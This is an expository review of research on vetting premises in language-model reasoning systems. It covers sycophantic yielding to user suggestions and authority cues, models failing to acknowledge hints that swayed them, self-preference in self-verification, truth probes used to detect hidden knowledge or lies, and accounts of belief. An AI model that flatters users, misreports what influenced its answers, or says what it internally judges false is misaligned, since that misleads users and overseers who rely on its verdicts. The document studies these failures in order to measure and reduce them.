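One study tested six models on 500 items from each of three collections: quarrels posted online, pairs of answers to compare, and debate questions. On the quarrels, average scores for the user's influence ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, so Mistral was about 3.3 times as likely to blame the poster when the user blamed the poster as when the user didn't. More certain wording generally had a stronger effect. Commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest and most consistent effect,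 and questions often had the weakest.

The scores are based on a ratio, so they depend on which answer is counted. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time when pushed towards yes and 60% of the time when pushed towards no. Counting yeses gives a score of 0.18, but counting noes gives 0.60 (40% against 10%) for the same behaviour. Scores also become very large when a share falls to zero. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, means that it chose answer A about 93% of the time when pushed towards it and never when pushed away. The score is finite only because the formula adds a millionth to each share.

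On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the user's suggestion, with a score of −0.35 when the user sounded most certain. It may have overcorrected, which would fit Parikh's finding that recent Claude models agree less when a question ends in "right?". The score may also come from the prompt, which put a sentence such as "It is certainly not the case" after the question and allowed only a one-word answer, so a "yes" could have meant agreement with the denial.

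Bhalla and Gligorić also found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helped some models on the debate questions but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. A longer prompt worked better for most models. It used ten worked examples to lead the model through what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite and if the user had suggested nothing. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score under the most certain wording from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence with this prompt, so it was not simply ignoring the user.

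### Suggestions about plain facts

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, come much closer to premise vetting, because they used yes-or-no questions about facts. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is London", and asked in separate prompts whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. They counted the model as following the prompt only if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and as following its memory if it did the reverse. The measure is:

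context-following rate = followed the prompt / (followed the prompt + followed memory)

The team tested each model only on facts for which the model had answered both questions correctly without the false statement. They expressed the false statements in 19 ways, producing about 66,000 sentences, and tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The most persuasive forms were commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), emotional appeals and appeals to an authority such as Wikipedia. Weak claims ("might be") were the least persuasive.

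In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models generally followed the false statements less often than smaller ones. Models with assistant training also usually followed them less often than their base versions. But Qwen3's assistant versions followed the prompt at a high rate whatever their size, and the 8B assistant's rate was about 10.6 percentage points higher than its base version's. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger assistant model will resist suggestions.

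The measure leaves out every pair in which the model said yes to both cities or no to both. If a suggestion makes a model affirm London without making it deny Paris, the rate doesn't change, but a vetting program would still accept the false premise. Some of the 19 forms also make it reasonable to follow the prompt. A model that says yes to London after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be going along with the supposition.

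An appeal to authority can sway a model much more than a user's opinion does. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. For most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

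The models answered in their own words, so these rates may not apply to yes-or-no verdicts. The results are still a reason to test both kinds of suggestion, since a model that doesn't follow a user's opinion may still follow a source's. The two kinds also had partly separate effects inside the model. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the pattern of activity associated with a source reduced agreement with wrong sources by about 70 percentage points but agreement with wrong users by only 17. Removing the pattern for users reduced agreement with wrong users by 42 points and with wrong sources by 11.

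A vetting program that supplies search results along with a premise should leave out labels such as "verified" unless somebody has verified the results. If the program adds the word to every result, it is not evidence. Some deference to sources is still reasonable, as is some deference to users, since a model that ignored every document would be of little use for looking things up.

### Asked directly or met in passing

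In these experiments, the model had to answer the disputed question. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines what happens when a false statement is only the background to another request. It uses 2,685 false statements from school and university subjects, in five languages. One prompt asked "Is the following statement true?" and quoted the statement. In the others, a student asked for search terms about the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers on it.

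Across seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65.3% of the replies to the student and professor prompts contained some objection to the false statement. Most models objected less often to these prompts than when asked directly whether the statement was true. The gap was smallest for the two Qwen 3.5 models. Models also objected less when the prompt attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

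In 29.4% of the replies to these requests, the model both affirmed the statement and objected to it. The affirmation often came first, so a program that checked only the opening could easily record a yes and miss the objection.

A model may suggest search terms for a statement without affirming that it is true, so the results don't show that the models would have answered yes in the remaining 34.7% of cases. They do show that a lack of objection is weak evidence for a premise. A model may write three premises and a conclusion without flagging a problem, or confirm that the conclusion follows from them, and still answer no when asked directly whether one of the premises is true.

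This is a good reason to vet premises in a separate step, as Entailer does. It also means that a model's accuracy when asked directly whether a premise is true is not a good estimate of how often it will notice a false premise while doing something else.

### What the vetting query gives away

Entailer queries the model on each premise by itself, but a program built around a chatbot can easily include the claim it is trying to prove. For example, it might send "We want to show that a magnet can attract a penny. Is it true that copper is magnetic?" This prompt indicates which answer would complete the proof.

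A program like Entailer tries to prove the wrong answer options too, so it is equally likely to include a hypothesis in this prompt whether the hypothesis is true or false. Its presence is therefore not evidence for the premise and should not change the model's probability that the premise is true.

A user's belief in the hypothesis may be weak evidence for it, but using that evidence to vet the premises makes the proof circular. If the model affirms "Copper is magnetic" because the user thinks that magnets attract pennies, and the program then presents this premise as support for the user's claim, it is presenting the user's own opinion as an independent reason to believe the claim.

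Telling the model which answer the program has chosen makes the same problem worse. "The answer is B because copper is magnetic. Is copper magnetic?" states the premise as fact before asking about it. Instructions in a template can do this by accident. For example, "Consider that copper is magnetic" is a command, the form of suggestion that swayed models most in both SWAY and the experiment by Du and colleagues.

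Asking the model whether the hypothesis influenced its verdict is not a reliable check. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggested answer and told them to name any information their answer depended on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but in at most one of four attempts without it. Nine models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 acknowledged them in 71% and 55% of cases, but in 65% and 23% of cases they also credited suggestions that had made no difference.

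A developer can use the same removal test on a vetting program by asking about each premise with and without the hypothesis. If repeated runs of each prompt agree but the two prompts get different verdicts, the added text probably caused the change. Normally the program should send only the premise, as a question. A premise such as "It is magnetic" needs some context, but the program can rewrite it as "Copper is magnetic" without mentioning what the proof is for.

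### When the model wrote the premise

In Entailer and similar systems, the model that judges a premise also wrote it. The model could favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own, or because the same gap in its knowledge that caused an error also keeps it from noticing the error. Hiding the authorship would help only in the first case.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models tended to stick with their own earlier answer when they could see it. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. In that case, the models changed their minds 33.2% of the time, not significantly different from 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

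*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a related "blind spot", in which models correct an error when it comes from an outside source but miss the same error in their own output. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. Part of the test exaggerates the problem because it uses errors the models had made naturally and left uncorrected, so their score on these was zero from the start. Adding the word "Wait" after an error often led the models to correct it, so they had the necessary knowledge.

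*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where it reads the text as outside material. The researchers expected this to avoid the blind spot but did not directly measure whether it did.

Other evidence suggests that models' preference for their own texts is small or can reverse. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models rated their agreement with short texts that they or other models had written. When the researchers hid the source, two of the models agreed slightly more with their own texts. When they told DeepSeek Reasoner that it was the author, it agreed less with texts on some topics, including politics.

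*Verification Mirage* (2026) covers the harder problem of shared errors. Models checked answers to questions about medical images, and they could favour their own answers over those of other models whether the answers were right or wrong, with a stronger preference on average for wrong answers. One explanation is that a model's mistakes usually come from something it doesn't know, so it is more likely to have the knowledge needed to catch another model's mistake than its own.

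None of these studies tests whether a model is more likely to accept a plain factual sentence it wrote than an equally true or false sentence from someone else. A developer could test this by having two models write premises, labelling the premises true or false by hand, and having each model vet both sets. If each model accepts more of its own false premises than the other model does, a model vetting its own premises misses errors that a second model would catch.

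Checking each premise in a new session, without mentioning its author, takes little effort and removes one possible source of bias. It doesn't help if the model learned a falsehood in training, though a different model that didn't learn it might catch the mistake.

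## When internal probes and spoken verdicts disagree

Rewording a question, reversing it or removing hints only produces another verdict from the model, but anyone who runs an open model can also check the verdict against a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's hidden states. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model answers yes to "Is Sting a police officer?" while a probe rates "no" as more likely. The hidden states may encode the right answer even when the model gives the wrong one. But the two can also disagree because the model is overconfident, because the question is posed in an awkward way, or because the probe has learned something other than truth.

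### How researchers train and test a probe

Researchers usually train a probe on simple labelled sentences, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "Indium has the symbol As" (false). For each sentence, they save the hidden state from one layer, usually at the last token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. The probe turns that hidden state into a probability:

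p(true) = sigmoid(w · (h − μ))

- h is the hidden state.
- μ (mu) is the average hidden state over the training sentences.
- w is the probe's list of weights, which researchers call a truth direction.

Logistic regression, a standard procedure, adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Alternatively, w can be the difference between the average hidden state of the true sentences and that of the false ones. Training a probe doesn't change the language model.

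A probe's good result on new sentences means more if those sentences are very different from the training ones, for example in topic or sentence type. A hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers, and a probe can use any pattern in them that happens to correlate with the labels. If all the training sentences are about cities, the pattern may separate true from false only for cities.

### Three kinds of disagreement

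Earlier research found that probes were slightly more accurate than models' own answers, and some researchers took this as a sign that models lie. Liu and colleagues examined the disagreements in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false statements written by crowdworkers). On BoolQ and CREAK, they took the model's verdict from the probabilities of "true" and "false", much as Entailer does. On SciQ, they compared the right answer with a wrong one. The table shows how often each method was right.

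| | Model's verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probe was always more accurate than the model's verdicts. For GPT-J, its lead was only 0.7 points on BoolQ but 20.6 on CREAK, where the verdicts were about as good as guessing. Because these figures measure accuracy rather than ranking, a new cut-off between yes and no might have closed part of the gap. For Qwen3-0.6B, a misplaced cut-off explained most of the probe's advantage, and changing it narrowed the gap.

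Liu and colleagues sort the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe are. The probabilities in these examples are invented:

- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. The model gives 0.95 to "yes" for the question about Sting, and the probe gives 0.55 to "no".
- In what they call deception, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The model again gives 0.95 to "yes", but the probe gives 0.95 to "no".
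- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions. The model gives 0.95 to the right answers about chemistry while the probe stays near 0.5, and the reverse happens with questions about musicians.

The word "deception" comes from earlier work and doesn't mean that these models intend to mislead anyone. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the verdict was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. CREAK had a significant number, but also many cases where the probe was wrong.

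Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. A method is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right. The probes on GPT-J were well calibrated, while the model's own probabilities were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. When the model gave a wrong answer a high probability, the probe often gave it a probability near 50%, which is much weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than a high probability for the right answer.

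The verdicts also contained information that the probes missed. A weighted average of the probe and verdict probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, higher than either method reached alone.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples of each question set and the model did not. To see how much this mattered, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's verdicts beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Entailer's model had also learned from labelled sentences, so a probe would probably add less to its verdicts than to those of a model without such training.

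### Removing the effect of the instruction

A model can also judge an answer correctly but fail to express that judgment as the prompt requires. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* tries to separate the judgment from its expression. In this October 2026 study, models answered questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and trivia, then judged whether their own answers were correct. The team kept the question and answer fixed and changed only the instruction, for example from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

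The team fitted a probe under the ordinary yes-or-no question and applied it unchanged to the other instructions. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters or full sentences hardly affected it. But when the model had to judge whether the answer was incorrect, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650, even though the answers were the same.

As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. One tracks the judgment, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The other tracks the word the model is about to output, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

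| | "Is it correct?" | "Is it incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Incorrect answer | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Under the ordinary question, both numbers correlate with correctness, so the probe adds them with equal weight. The sum is 2 for the correct answer and −2 for the incorrect one. Under the negated question, the sum is 0 for both answers, so the probe can't distinguish them.

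Subtracting the hidden states that the same answer produces under the two questions isolates the part that causes the trouble. The difference is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2) for the correct answer and (0, −2) for the incorrect one. The judgment cancels out, leaving a difference only in the second number.

With real hidden states, the team calculated such differences for many inputs and pairs of instructions, then used a method called singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which the differences mostly varied. These directions make up the expression subspace, which typically had eight dimensions out of several thousand. If the columns of a matrix E are these directions, then removing them from the probe's weights w gives:

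isolated weights = w − EEᵀw

The term EEᵀw is the part of w inside the subspace. In the toy example, w changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the probe then gives 1 for the correct answer and −1 for the incorrect one under both questions. The team calls the repaired probe's output the isolated judgment.

The table shows the average AUROC for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The last column is for a probe the team fitted with labels for that particular instruction. The team left out the four unusual instructions when estimating the subspace.

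| Instruction | Ordinary probe | Isolated judgment | Verdict margin | Probe fitted to the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yes or no | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.788 | 0.815 |
| Negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.665 | 0.805 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.617 | 0.805 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.593 | 0.803 |
| 0 means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.769 | 0.810 |

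The models also judged whether a conclusion followed from a premise and whether a response was safe. When the team negated these questions, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.866 to 0.504 for entailment and from 0.903 to 0.480 for safety, which is close to guessing, as in the toy example. The isolated judgment scored 0.827 and 0.891, respectively. For Qwen2.5 14B on trivia, negation lowered the ordinary probe's score to 0.174, so it ranked most pairs backwards. This happens if the probe gives more weight to the word the model is about to say than to the model's judgment.

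Six other models showed the same pattern. In the largest, Qwen2.5 32B, the ordinary probe fell to 0.42 under the negated question, while the isolated judgment scored within 0.007 of a probe fitted to that question. None of these models is nearly as capable as today's best, and the method needs access to hidden states, which users of commercial models normally don't have.

"Label-free" in the title applies only to the subspace, and the probe still learns from labelled answers. The team also needed negated questions from other tasks to find the right directions. When they used only differences between answer formats, the isolated judgment scored only 0.733 under the negated question.

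A probe fitted to the correct answers might predict them without recovering the model's own judgment. The team therefore fitted a second probe to the model's verdicts on the ordinary question, right or wrong, removed the expression subspace, and applied the probe to the hidden states under the negated question. Where the model's verdicts on the two questions conflicted, the probe typically predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953, so these hidden states still tracked that verdict.

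The instruction disrupted the probe mainly in the later layers. Halfway through the models' layers, an ordinary probe scored 0.786 under the plain question and 0.783 under the negated one. Nine tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 and 0.632. A developer who has to use unusual instructions could therefore avoid much of the problem by probing an earlier layer.

With the plain question, the probe's lead over the model's own margin was only 0.027. The lead fell to 0.004 (0.885 against 0.881) when the models judged answers taken from the question sets instead of their own. In models like these, a probe would therefore add little to a premise check that asks plainly and uses a sensible cut-off. Direct questioning also does fairly well at detecting lies. Anthropic reports an average AUROC of 0.82 when a model classified its own statements as truthful or not, including lies that researchers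 had trained it to tell. Anthropic's best method, which also worked by prompting a model, reached 0.88.

### Probes that fail on "not"

The doubts about probes go back to Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained probes on LLaMA 30B's hidden states for true and false statements about animals, cities and other topics, then tested the probes on statements about science. The probes were right about 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this accuracy only to 53% to 60%.

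They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on statements and their negations and requires the two probabilities to sum to one, that is, a complement discrepancy of zero. It also rewards confident answers, since otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything. Its inventors reported accuracy often above 80%, but Levinstein and Herrmann got 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies both requirements perfectly without tracking truth.

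They also describe a deeper problem that better training data would not remove. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, and most of the true ones are also widely believed and found in textbooks. A probe that detects common belief would do as well on these sentences as one that detects truth. It might even do better where the labels are wrong. For example, one widely used dataset labels the claim that humans have five senses as true, though it is scientifically doubtful. A probe that detects common belief would fail on popular misconceptions, where a premise check most needs help.

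Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the failure on negated statements. They describe a hidden state as approximately:

h = topic average + τ · g + τ · p · s

- τ (tau) is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.
- p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.
- g is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both kinds of statement.
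- s is a direction that points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along g + s, and a probe trained only on these statements learns that direction. Among negated statements, true and false ones differ along g − s, so the s component of the probe's direction points the wrong way. If that component is large enough, accuracy on negated statements falls below 50%, as it did for Levinstein and Herrmann.

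The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements and separate the two directions. Bürger and colleagues did this, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The direction g separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, whether or not the statements were negated. It also worked for German translations and for sentences joined by "and" or "or", neither of which was in the training data. A classifier based on g was about 94% accurate on topics it had not seen.

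They also tested it on replies from role-play scenarios, such as one in which the model plays an estate agent who hides a termite problem. It correctly classified about 94% of 104 clear-cut replies as honest or lying, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The sample is small, and one of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. This suggests that models also have topic-specific patterns that correlate with truth, which a probe trained on a single topic can pick up. The researchers therefore trained on an equal number of statements from each topic. They caution that other kinds of statement may reveal further directions, and that their findings may not hold for larger models.

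### How far a truth direction transfers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later trained probes at every layer of four models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for simple statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. They handled negated statements well only from the middle layers onwards.

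Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues found that, at the same layer of their model, the general direction and the direction that reverses with negation each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. The reversing direction dominated in earlier layers and the general one in later layers. In their view, the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal feature of how models represent truth.

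Probes also transferred much less well as the number of steps needed to check a statement grew. The team tested this with counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and equations with up to three operations. Probes could separate true from false versions of these only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, in which truth directions transferred well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to MMLU and TriviaQA, two broad sets of questions.

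Instructing the model to assess correctness also changed the probes and could improve their transfer to factual statements. In the experiments on isolated judgments, there was a similar benefit within one task. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer, before the prompt had asked about correctness, and 0.812 right after the question. The model seems to do part of its judging only when asked, so a developer using a probe should still include the vetting question in the prompt.

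Probes do best on short premises like "Steel is a metal" and are less reliable on premises that contain a calculation.

### What a probe finds, the model may not use

Even an accurate probe may rely on information that plays no part in the model's answers. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a person who forecasts stock prices perfectly by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks. Levinstein and Herrmann also cite a 2023 paper by Harding, which argues that a pattern counts as a representation only if the system uses it. A probe that fails also proves little, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

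Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the hidden state and watching the verdict. In the study of isolated judgments, the team added the ordinary probe's direction to the hidden states three quarters of the way through the model. Each standard deviation they added raised the raw score for the answer meaning "correct", relative to the one meaning "incorrect", by 2.39 when the answers were yes and no, by 1.30 when A meant correct, and by 0.46 when B did. Random directions had almost no effect.

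If the intervention had only made the letter A more likely, the result when B meant "correct" would have been negative. Assuming the two effects add, the direction pushed towards "correct" by 0.88 and towards the letter A by 0.42. So the model uses some of what the probe reads, but the effect on final verdicts was modest. Going from one standard deviation against the direction to one along it raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points when the answers were yes and no, and by 2.7 when B meant "correct".

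The team pushed along the ordinary probe's direction, which has about half of its squared length in the expression subspace. They did not push along the isolated direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the isolated judgment when it answers.

### Hidden factual knowledge

Stronger evidence that verdicts can miss what a model has learned comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers to a question about it:

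K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measures knowledge with K, the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal states gets a higher K than any method that uses only its output probabilities. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing.

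The probe's K was higher than that of the best output-based method for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. The best output-based method in every case was the probability of the word "True" when the model was asked whether a proposed answer was correct, which is close to Entailer's direct score. This method ranked answers better than the model's probability of generating them did, so a model can score some correct answers highly even though it seldom generates them.

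One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (counted as correct) | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.002 |

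The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so its K is 1. The probability of "True" ranks five of the eight pairs correctly, for a K of 0.625. But a premise check has to accept or reject each sentence. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would accept the incorrect answers "BMW Group" and "BMW" if it used the probability of "True", and reject both correct answers if it used the probe's scores. Even a perfect ranking of the answers to one question doesn't provide a cut-off that works across questions.

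For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. A program that has the model write the premises can't check a fact the model never writes. When the team used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

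As in the GPT-J experiments, the probe was trained on labelled questions, unlike the output-based methods. Those questions covered the same four relations as the test questions, so some of the probe's lead may come from training on those relations.

### Deciding which to believe

When a probe and a yes-or-no verdict disagree about a statement, exactly one of them is right. A developer with some labelled premises can work out how often it is the probe. If g is the probe's lead in accuracy and d is the share of premises on which the two disagree, then:

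share of disagreements in which the probe is right = 1/2 + g / (2d)

For GPT-J on BoolQ, the probe's lead in accuracy over the verdict, g, was 0.007. If the two disagreed on 10% of the questions, the probe would have been right in only 53.5% of those cases, so a disagreement would have been little help in deciding which to believe. On CREAK, g was 0.206. If the disagreement rate was 40%, the probe would have been right in about 76% of the disagreements, which is a good reason to doubt the verdict when they differ. The labelled premises have to resemble the ones the program will check, because a probe's lead on one kind of statement may not carry over to another.

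A disagreement is evidence against the verdict if the probe has been accurate on similar premises and the verdict changes with the wording of the prompt. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether "Steel is a metal" is correct, and yes again when asked whether it is incorrect, while the probe favours "correct" both times. The second yes is then probably a failure to express the model's internal judgment, and the developer can avoid it by asking only whether the statement is correct.

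The probe is more likely to be wrong than the verdict if the premise differs from anything in the probe's training data. For example, if a probe trained on affirmative statements rejects "Copper is not magnetic", the word "not" may be the cause. If a probe accepts a popular misconception that the model says is false, the probe may be tracking what people commonly believe.

A disagreement between the probe and the verdict often doesn't discredit either one. If a model gives a premise a 0.95 probability of being true and the probe gives it 0.48, the probe is unsure and hardly contradicts the verdict. Liu and colleagues found that models were often overconfident in such cases, so the program should look the premise up instead of changing the yes to a no.

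When the probe and the spoken verdict both indicate that a premise is true, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both come from the same model and can reflect the same mistake it learned in training.

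## Whether a yes amounts to belief

Entailer defines a model's beliefs as the statements it answers yes to. Philosophers, however, usually use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. A person can have that attitude without expressing it, and can also say yes to something they don't believe.

### Assent as one sign among several

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Belief* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the main accounts of belief. On the dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. Someone who believes P would normally agree when asked about P, be surprised to find P false, accept Q after learning that P implies Q, and rely on P when making plans. Agreement is only one of these dispositions, and other motives can suppress it. For example, a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong had good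 reason not to say so.

The rival accounts don't equate belief with giving an answer either. Representationalists require a stored representation that the believer can use in reasoning. Functionalists define belief by its typical causes and effects. One typical effect of believing P is asserting P, but only in conditions that favour sincere expression. Interpretationists attribute a belief when doing so lets them predict behaviour as that of a rational agent.

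On any of these accounts, a model that believes "Steel is a metal" should do more than affirm the sentence. For example, it should warn a user who plans to put a steel bowl in a microwave. Entailer's model did not consistently show one of the dispositions, since it sometimes affirmed the premises of a rule but rejected the conclusion.

A premise's use in an Entailer proof does not show that the model believes it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing a sentence typically involves treating it as true in relevant reasoning. But in Entailer the program puts the premise into the proof, and the model only scores whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. It could do this just as well for premises it judges false.

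### Four criteria for a belief inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for treating a model's internal representations as beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They focus on internal representations because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can elicit a person's degrees of belief by offering bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. But researchers can read and alter a model's hidden states, which they can't easily do with a person. The criteria don't apply directly to a yes, which is an output, but each one still bears on how well a yes could indicate whatever the model represents internally.

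Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion says that readings of a model's beliefs should be reasonably accurate on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The criterion applies to a model's verdicts taken together, not to a single yes. Qwen3-0.6B's verdicts failed it because the model affirmed every conclusion, valid or not. The criterion doesn't require accuracy on every subject, so a model could still believe, falsely, that copper is magnetic.

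To be coherent, yes-or-no beliefs should be logically consistent, or nearly so, and degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Coherence also requires that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning not change the belief that researchers extract. And if the extraction method works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should also work for the two joined by "and". Verdicts can meet all these requirements to some degree, and a developer can measure how well they do so without an answer key. But coherence doesn't show that the verdicts represent truth, because a representation of common belief could be coherent too, as Herrmann and Levinstein note.

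Uniformity requires the same method of decoding for all subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. We can decode a verdict by counting "yes" as affirming the statement, or by counting any score above a cut-off as a yes. Counting "yes" as affirming the statement is fairly safe after a plain question but often fails after "Do you not agree?" Using a cut-off is less reliable, because the best cut-off changed when researchers reworded the question and might also change between subjects.

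The last criterion, use, is the one a yes can't meet by itself. The model must tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output. A vetting program reads the yes and closes the session, so the model never uses its answer for anything. To illustrate a test for use, Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on the representation.

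All four criteria come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein defend them partly by arguing that representations that satisfy them would be useful for interpreting a model. They too therefore appeal to usefulness, but their criteria are much stricter than Entailer's definition of belief.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

A defender of the simpler definition could answer that saying yes is an assertion, and that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that speakers present themselves as believing it is raining in the first half, then deny believing it in the second.

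In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise that such sentences are odd. They selected 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", from a language model's output and combined each with three different endings, "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". They asked the models to imagine that a person called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and then either to answer whether it made sense or to rate its acceptability from 1 to 7. They averaged the results over five versions of each question.

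The study tested eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, along with Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning on and off. People in an earlier study accepted the ordinary sentence most often, the contradiction least often and Moore's sentence in between. All the models ranked the sentences in the same order as people did, except Haiku with reasoning on.

None of the model families became more willing to accept the sentence when the team paraphrased its second half or inserted other material, so the models had not just memorised a string of words. But the situation mattered a great deal. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that." Reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it, so the oddness should disappear. Acceptance rose by an average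 of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the ordinary sentence.

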